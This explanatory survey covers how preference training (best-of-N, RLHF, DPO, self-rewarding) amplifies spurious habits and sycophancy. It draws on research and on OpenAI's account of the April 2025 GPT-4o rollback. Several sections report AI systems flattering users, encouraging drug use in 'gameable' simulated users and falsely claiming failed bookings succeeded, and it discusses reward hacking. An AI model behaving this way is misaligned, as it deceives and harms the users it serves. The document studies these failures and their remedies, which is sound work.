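In the main experiment, the habit appeared mostly on certain kinds of prompt. Hahm and colleagues also built a version that showed it about equally often on all prompts, which makes the effect of selection easier to calculate. If a share p of the replies is biased and every biased reply beats every unbiased one, best-of-N returns an unbiased reply only when all N samples are unbiased:

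$$P(\text{biased reply selected})=1-(1-p)^N$$

With one sample per prompt, 45.4% of this version's replies were biased.

| N | Formula with p = 0.454 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 97.2% |

The measured rates are below those the formula predicts but follow them fairly closely. With N = 2, both samples are biased 20.6% of the time and exactly one is biased 49.6% of the time. To reach 65.0%, the biased reply has to win about 90% of the pairs in which only one is biased. If neither quality nor the reward model were connected to the habit, the rate would stay at 45.4% for every N.

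Differences between prompts also lower the measured rates, because a prompt on which the model never shows the habit adds nothing to the rate, however many replies the developer samples. These differences matter more in the main experiment, where the rate rose from 20% to 60% at N = 16, while the formula with p = 0.20 predicts 97%.

### A fair scorer can spread the habit too

Hahm and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model, which had learned from the biased pairs, with four public ones that had not been trained on them. The bias rate under best-of-N still rose with N. When replies had similar content, the public models scored the version with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time. But the starting model's biased replies were better than its other replies, so the public models gave them higher scores.

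The RLHF formula gives the same result. Suppose the policy writes good replies with the habit 45% of the time and good replies without it 1% of the time. If the reward model scores both kinds equally, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 45 to 1 even as poor replies disappear. To make the two kinds equally common, the reward model would have to score replies with the habit lower by β log 45 (about 3.8β).

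Hahm and colleagues built another starting model whose biased replies were only slightly better than its unbiased ones, and its preference pairs still favoured biased replies. Only the chosen reply was biased in 22.56% of pairs, and only the rejected reply in 0.66%, so the biased reply won 97% of the pairs that contained one of each. The bias rate rose from 11.0% at N = 1 to 33.2% at N = 16. One would expect this from a consistent judge, especially when the developer keeps only the best and worst of four replies.

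When the two kinds of reply were about equally good, rejected replies were biased slightly more often than chosen ones (9.21% against 5.74%), and the habit did not spread. The difference in quality therefore drives the effect.

The biased pairs can also affect a model that doesn't already link quality with the habit. Hahm and colleagues trained two smaller models with reward models built from the original biased pairs. When reply quality peaked, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are far smaller than the rise to 100%, which suggests that most of the effect requires a policy that already has the link.

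A small share of affected pairs can be enough to bias a reward model. When Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen reply was biased into an ordinary human-preference dataset, the bias began to spread once such pairs made up 5% of it. The increase was about as large as with the fully biased dataset. A developer who reads a hundred random pairs would see about five of these and might not notice anything odd.

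### Remedies and what they cost

Hahm and colleagues tested three existing methods for making reward models more robust. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal summary of a reply to try to discard details unrelated to preference. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds pairs in which the rejected reply answers a different prompt, so that features unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected replies.

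| Reward model | Highest bias rate in RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the habit but lost most of the improvement in quality. WARM improved quality, but the habit took over. In the test with similar replies, WARM scored the one with "AI" higher 97% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. Averaging reward models helps when they make different errors, but here they all learned the same error from the same pairs.

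Repeated RLHF, which retrains the reward model with fresh pairs and restarts the policy each round, did somewhat better. The habit spread as quickly as before in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five. By then, both replies contained "AI" in 65% of the pairs, so its presence could not explain which reply was preferred in those pairs. But quality also improved more slowly in round five.

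The word still strongly predicted the winner in the remaining pairs. In 16.88% of all pairs, only the chosen reply contained it, while in 0.04% only the rejected reply did. Since 5% was enough to spread the habit in the other experiment, dilution alone may not explain the improvement. When both replies were biased, GPT-4.1 may have preferred the one that mentioned AI less often, which would have taught the new reward model to penalise repetition. Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

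Part of the loss of quality comes from the experiment's design. The starting model wrote few good replies without the habit, so a reward model that favored replies without it had few good ones to promote. An ordinary assistant that can explain a bank hold with or without an advert might lose much less quality.

The researchers also tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 replies to each of 200 prompts and testing whether the high-scoring and low-scoring replies formed separate clusters in a language model's internal representations. The test flagged 50 prompts, compared with two for an ordinary model. However, 56% of the flagged prompts were false positives, and the test missed 44% of the prompts it should have flagged. Good and bad replies can form separate clusters without any unwanted habit, so the test can at most help a person decide where to look.

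Hahm and colleagues conclude that developers need to separate quality from the habit somewhere in the process, and that using a different reward model is not enough.

### Breaking the link in the data

One way to separate the habit from quality is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ in the habit, such as the same explanation with and without the advert. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random. In the earlier example with two kinds of pair, adding one tie for every ordinary pair lowers the advert's weight from 1 to 0.25 times the weight of a point of quality, according to the formula of Moya and colleagues. The weight on quality rises slightly.

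Some ties help more than others. A tie's push on the trained policy is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the scores the policy already gives the two replies, so the push is zero when the policy is indifferent. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the ties with the largest gaps. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality. The researchers then reversed the correlation. With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 75% for 500 random ties.

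The hotel test was easy to build because the researchers had defined what made a hotel good. With real replies, someone has to know which habit to vary and confirm that the two versions are equally good. In the discussion under their post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers agree that ties cannot take a model beyond the best available quality check. Ties only reduce the model's reliance on features that this check can rule out.

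Developers can also add pairs in which the habit loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite rejected replies to add a feature such as jargon, then paired them with the original chosen replies. After training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with people about jargon less often, by 17 percentage points, and their average score on a general benchmark hardly changed. But for lists and other structured formats, which people often like, disagreement rose from 13% to 17%. Unlike ties, which teach a model to ignore a feature, these pairs teach it to avoid the feature, so they can overcorrect.

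Another approach is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests this on simulated robot tasks. As the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, methods without reasons soon stopped improving, while the method with reasons kept improving. But collecting a reason for every pair can be expensive.

### Does the link arise by itself?

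Nobody has shown this kind of runaway amplification in an ordinary training run. Hahm and colleagues built the link on purpose and leave open whether it develops naturally.

Weaker links exist in real preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many public reward models. When only one reply used lists or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Raters may like lists, which is a separate problem from the one here, but jargon looks more like a confound. On pairs of replies that differed mainly in jargon, reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time.

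The 54.4% for jargon is far below the 99.7% in the experiment with "AI" and closer to the small preferences that took dozens of rounds to dominate in Ferbach and colleagues' curation loop. The replies in that collection came from many sources, so these figures don't show how strongly a single model's good replies share its habits.

### Pairs from one model or from several

If a policy's good replies all share a habit, adding good replies from another model might break the link between that habit and quality. It also makes the data more varied. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that mixing sources can make a model much less safe.

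They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of preference data, using 10,000 prompts related to safety. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge how often it fully complied. These are the averages over the six models:

| Source of the pairs | Average compliance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| model's own replies, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
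| eleven models' replies, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| original dataset with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| six models' replies, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's reply chosen, own reply rejected | 54% | 30–66% |
| larger model's reply chosen, own reply rejected | 55% | 33–69% |
| human-chosen reply from the dataset, own reply rejected | 57% | 31–69% |

Pairs drawn entirely from the model's own replies gave the lowest rate for all six models. Some of the margins are small, such as 27% against 30% for one Qwen model, and 100 requests are too few to establish a difference of that size. By a cruder measure, which searches for stock refusal phrases, the eleven-model pool was at least as safe as the model's own pairs for every model. The advantage of a model's own pairs over a ranked pool is therefore uncertain. The three worst methods did far worse under GPT-4o's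 grading, and all three labeled replies by their source.

Authorship can confound the labels in the same way the advert did. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen reply and the trainee wrote every rejected one, any trait that distinguishes the two models' replies predicts the label perfectly. The trainee can then learn to sound like GPT-4o without learning what made the chosen replies safe.

Wang and colleagues measured this through linear separability, meaning how well a classifier that adds up weighted features of the text can tell chosen replies from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. When the model being trained wrote both the chosen and rejected replies, the groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

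The quick fall in the loss is harmful because DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−gap), where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. The weight starts at 50% and falls to about 0.25% once differences in style have produced a gap of 6. The pair then has almost no further influence on the model, even if the model has learned nothing from it about safety.

Very low separability can also be a problem. If a classifier can hardly distinguish the two groups of replies, they may differ too little in safety, or the labels may be inconsistent. Across models and datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest compliance at moderate separability.

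They also tried to identify the superficial cue. Compliance was 51% for one model trained on human-chosen replies paired with its own. It was 49% after matching the average length of the replies, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose replies were equally relevant. None of these changes solved the problem, so the cue is probably a combination of many small differences.

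### Learning who wrote the reply

The DPO formulas show what happens when the writer decides the label. If writer C produces every chosen reply and writer R every rejected one, the score that best predicts the labels is log(p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)), where p_C and p_R are the two writers' own probabilities for the reply. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

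This formula does not include the quality of a reply. If C is twice as likely as R to write a reply, the formula doubles that reply's probability with β = 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 with β = 0.1, before rescaling. If R is the reference model, β = 1 gives exactly C's distribution. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which the ideal policy would exaggerate every difference between C and R. Training normally stops well before reaching this policy, but it moves the model in that direction.

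Olmo 3's developers built just under half of its preference pairs without comparing the replies. In these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user objected to a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

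The preference data contained no obvious examples of a model wrongly giving in to a user's correction. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed this behaviour. But Qwen3-32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs of replies from these two models, it gave up correct answers 35% of the time, and swapping the labels on the same pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%.

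They then trained 15 more models on replies from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the writers.

Removing suspicious pairs had little effect, even when the researchers discarded up to 60,000, because the difference between the writers was spread thinly across the whole dataset. A developer would probably not find it by reading individual pairs. It is more practical to measure the two writers' behaviour before generating the pairs, although the developer has to know which behaviours to measure.

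When a judge chooses between replies from a varied pool of models, the label depends less on which model wrote the reply. Olmo 3's other large set of pairs came from 23 models, and GPT-4.1 picked the winners. Training on that set alone produced less than half the increase that training on the full dataset did. Some of the effect remained, perhaps because larger models win more comparisons and also tend to give in more often.

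Outside replies can still be useful. *AIR* (2025) compares several mixtures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the number of pairs per prompt and the distribution of quality gaps the same. Pairing one of the model's own replies with each of four outside replies gave the best results on general benchmarks, 2.56 points above pairs of its own replies and 1.38 above pairs of outside replies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the source of the pairs made almost no difference on general tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggests that the model's own replies help most where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and matter little for open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

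For the support assistant, a developer could have another model rewrite the assistant's best replies without the advert, then pair each rewrite with its original as a tie. The rewrites would carry traces of the other model's style, but that style would not predict the label because the winner of each tie is random. If both replies in the ordinary pairs came from the assistant, authorship would not predict the label there either.

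## Why does training on user feedback make a model more agreeable?

People who rate replies to their own questions often care whether the reply agrees with them, whereas the raters in Hahm and colleagues' experiments had no interest in the word "AI".

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it is mistaken. If the customer with two charges writes, "I think you billed me twice," a sycophantic reply agrees with her, which is pleasant but false. An accurate reply explains the bank hold, which means telling her she is wrong. Sycophancy is harder to spot than an advert because the same sycophantic reply would be correct for a customer who really did pay twice.

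### From a slight preference to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how raters' liking for agreement changes the policy. Take a prompt x that contains a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the share of the starting policy's replies that agree. RLHF multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β). If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones, the share of agreeing replies changes by

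$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimisation, where β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly p(1 − p)Δ/β. Here Δ is the reward gap, the average score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

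The gap comes from the raters. A comparison between two agreeing replies can't show how agreement fares against correction, so Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, with one reply of each kind. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

where y₁ is a random agreeing reply, y₀ is a random correcting one, and P is the share of raters who prefer y₁. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits them exactly, the logarithm equals r(y₁) − r(y₀). Averaging over all mixed pairs then gives B = Δ, so any average preference for agreement becomes a reward gap of the same size.

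Suppose the policy has only one reply of each kind and agrees 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply. Then B = log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β):

| β | Share of agreeing replies |
|---|---|
| before training | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, a 55–45 split among raters becomes a 76–24 split in the replies. The result also depends on the starting rate of agreement, so a policy that was accurate on the facts and initially agreed only 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time.

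B depends on how strongly raters prefer a reply as well as how often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is reckless and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, yet B is about −0.09 because raters reject the reckless reply much more strongly than they prefer the mild ones. Very weak optimisation would then make agreement slightly rarer. But once β falls below about 10, the mild agreeing replies dominate the exponential average, and at β = 1 the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 37%, whereas a developer who relied on the sign of B would expect it to fall.

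The result also weakens when the reward model fits the raters imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap that allows for such errors. If every win probability lies between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points is enough to make this limit negative for a 55–45 preference, so the gap is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers took thousands of factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or doubts the model's answer. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, and three public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies (best-of-N) then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.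 The agreeing and correcting replies were written under different instructions, so part of the gap in scores could reflect a warmer or more confident tone.

Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the mistake in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this, but users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts.

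### A penalty for agreement

The correction they propose subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the two-reply example, λ is 0.20 at every β, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this penalty gives the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing replies or among correcting replies, so whatever else the model learned about tone or clarity within each group remains. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the average score by about 0.09 points, all of which came from agreeing more often.

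The larger difficulty in penalising agreement with mistaken users is getting the necessary information. The developer needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement implied by what a reply leaves out. They also need to know which users are wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The developer can check a claimed double charge against billing records, but many questions have no such record. During training, the model may also learn to endorse a user's mistaken belief in ways the detector misses, which is another case of reward hacking.

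Computing λ for each prompt takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts. This keeps average agreement at its starting level but overcorrects on some prompts and undercorrects on others. Neither version removes the sycophancy the model had before RLHF. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

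### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI gave a more detailed explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check",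 and added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores the correcting reply 0.5 higher, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 2 higher. If the primary and thumbs signals are weighted 90% and 10%, the correcting reply leads by 0.25, but if they are weighted 75% and 25%, it trails by 0.125. If the two replies start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the correcting reply's share would end at 92% in the first case and 22% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI gave no weights.

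OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the results of the automated and A/B tests, and released the update.

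The A/B test was a poor way to settle that question. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so if users reward agreement, a more agreeable model does better in the test for the same reason it did in training.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block releases over problems with behaviour or personality even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more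 control over the model's personality.

Outsiders have inferred their own explanations for the episode. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, blames lapses in quality control during training. It also relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, links the episode to the timing of ratings, because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. OpenAI also presented its own explanation tentatively, as an early assessment, and neither of its posts describes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

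### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

Meta has published figures for similar training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this score and on scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

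| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The third version sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even though nobody had asked to stop. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals too low.

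Yet across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, the rating model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts. So a rating model can predict how users will react to ordinary models and still be a harmful training target. The same problem occurred with the reward models that scored well on accuracy tests but produced worse policies.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes further problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users seldom rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to answer at length instead of asking. In the support conversation, it might skip the question about dates. Some kinds of conversation attract more thumbs-up than others, so a reward model can end up scoring the kind of conversation instead of the reply. It can also credit the last reply for a user's good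 mood that began earlier. Meta's team therefore used the thumbs model only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies and kept it out of reinforcement learning.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a newer method that predicts several user behaviours over different time spans instead of one immediate reaction. If a policy scores higher on one of them in an unwanted way, the developer can see which one and penalise that gain.

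### Different replies for different users

A conversation also contains clues about the user who will rate it, so a policy can learn to adapt its behaviour to that user. Ratings from paid annotators mostly lack this weakness.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. Language models played people who asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice, or a view on politics. After each round, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single replies labelled good or bad. When all the simulated users could be swayed, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when the user wanted encouragement,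 and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a follow-up test of the version with personal problems, only some of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Descriptions of the users hinted at the difference, for example by suggesting that someone was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

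A small group is enough because the RLHF formula applies to each prompt x separately, regardless of how common x is. If x includes clues about the user, the ideal policy gives each kind of user whatever that kind rewards, regardless of what the other 98% reward. In practice, the training data must still include enough of the rare users for the model to learn the difference, and 2% was enough here. If the model gave harmful replies to nine in ten of them and nobody else, the overall rate would be 1.8%, which a developer could easily miss.

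Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour when 2% of users were gameable. The trained model's scores were no different from the starting model's. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved some of the test scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

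No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Evidence from real users is more limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could undermine their control over their own beliefs and choices. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The study also doesn't show that a model had learned to seek such ratings, but it suggests that real ratings would reward some of the behaviour in the simulations. Users' tastes may also shift as they get used to a model.

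### What users know that a dataset does not

Most users never press a feedback button, but many react in writing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 108 real conversations. More than half of those turns contained feedback, usually a complaint, a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

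Extracting this feedback adds more noise. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to find it in full conversations, the model caught only 36% of the turns with feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Training on replies rewritten to address complaints helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate the feedback because the judges are at fault. They planted errors in good replies and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. They did the same with 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. A judge model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem:

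| Replies | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted errors | large | 86% | 96% |
| planted errors | small | 43% | 78% |
| real complaints | large | 70% | 89% |
| real complaints | small | 26% | 53% |

When another judge compared the two revisions directly, it often chose the wrong one. When a complaint was real and only the revision with feedback resolved it, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on this judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback wasn't worth collecting.

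The results for planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew the reply contained an error. For real complaints, "resolved" means that the revision did what the user asked. If the user was mistaken, giving in would count as a success, and the judge that preferred the other revision might have been right. The check on real complaints also agreed only weakly with a human annotator. A filtering model classified just 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, such as a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan.

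Even so, users supply information that paid annotators cannot. Han and colleagues note that annotators follow a company's guidelines, while users have their own goals and know whether a reply served them. Users also bring new situations. In an A/B test reported in *CharacterFlywheel*, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version gained 10.6% more on a measure of how much people used it than one trained on prompts from older versions. The test measured engagement rather than accuracy, but it shows that conversations are valuable even when the ratings are unreliable.

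The form of the feedback also affects how safely a developer can use it. When the customer gives a thumbs-up on the 3rd to a promised refund, she is rating a promise she can't yet check. If she writes on the 8th that the second charge is still on her card, the developer can compare her report with the billing records before training on it. Her report also contains information that no earlier dataset could contain.

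## What goes wrong when a model grades its own replies?

Most customers never give feedback, so a developer may ask the assistant itself which of two replies was better. This costs little and supplies new labels in every round, but the same model writes and grades the replies. If it has learned something false about how refunds work, it may make a false promise and then grade that reply highly.

### From written principles to self-rewarding

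*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early method that partly replaced human raters. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used it to revise replies and to pick the less harmful of two. They trained a reward model on those picks and kept it fixed during reinforcement learning, while people still labeled replies for helpfulness. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, but with too much training it became harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies to such requests.

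A fixed reward model can't improve along with the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, therefore removed it and had the policy do the grading. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and fine-tuned it on 3,200 exchanges written by people. They also gave it 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only those where the grades matched people's ranking of the replies. Each round then had five steps:

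1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, using existing ones as examples.
2. The policy writes four replies to each prompt.
3. The policy grades every reply three times from 0 to 5, using five written criteria, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair, unless their grades are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the policy for the next round.

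"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports two rounds of training, with 3,964 preference pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model's grading also seemed to improve, although neither round included new examples of grading. It agreed with people about which of two replies was better 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second.

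The average reply also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. The researchers themselves compared replies to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their judgments followed the same trend as GPT-4's. The model improved little on mathematics and logical reasoning, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1%.

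The grading test used replies that people had written, so it shows little about how well the model grades its own later replies, which were longer and probably more alike.

The loop also relied on outside help. The researchers used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare versions of the policy during training and decide when to stop. People wrote the grading criteria, and the wording mattered. Before the model had seen any examples of grading, it agreed with people on 65% of pairs with these criteria, but on only 27% with a differently worded five-point scale, perhaps because that scale produced many ties.

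### When the chosen and rejected replies grow alike

Self-rewarding can run out of useful pairs even if the grades are right. In the notation of the DPO loss, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The last bracket is the change in the model's weights that makes the chosen reply more probable, minus the change that does the same for the rejected one. The factor before it is DPO's scaling factor for the pair. It starts at one half for every pair, so at the start of training the difference between pairs comes from the bracket. If the two replies are near-paraphrases, the two changes almost cancel.

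In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two replies. They then ran four rounds of self-rewarding with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The representations of chosen and rejected replies became more similar, and the gap between GPT-4o-mini's grades for them shrank ninefold.

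A small gap in quality between two replies shrinks the gradient, which would be harmless if the model had nothing left to learn. It also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose each grade contains a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If one reply is a full point better, the judge ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. If it is only a ninth of a point better, that falls to 56%, and the policy trains on labels that are only slightly better than chance.

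*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on a model that predicts how computer environments respond to commands, describes an extreme case. The developers showed a judge the model's prediction and the real output and asked which was real. When the two were identical, the reward was meaningless whichever one the judge picked, and training barely made progress.

Wang and colleagues address this problem by taking the two replies in a pair from different stages of training. In each round, the current policy and the initial one each write seven replies to a prompt, and the current policy grades all fourteen. The chosen reply is the current policy's highest-graded one. The rejected reply is the initial policy's lowest-graded one, unless the current policy wrote one with an even lower grade.

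DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more replies. If the best of them gets a higher grade than the chosen reply, it takes that reply's place. The researchers then discard the future model and train the current policy on the improved pairs. A round costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, so they compared two rounds of the full method with four rounds of self-rewarding:

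| Training | Rounds | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | – | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| rejected replies from the initial policy | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| the same, with chosen replies from the future model | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the old rejected replies, and the future model adds little. The whole method helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model much less, raising its corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.7%.

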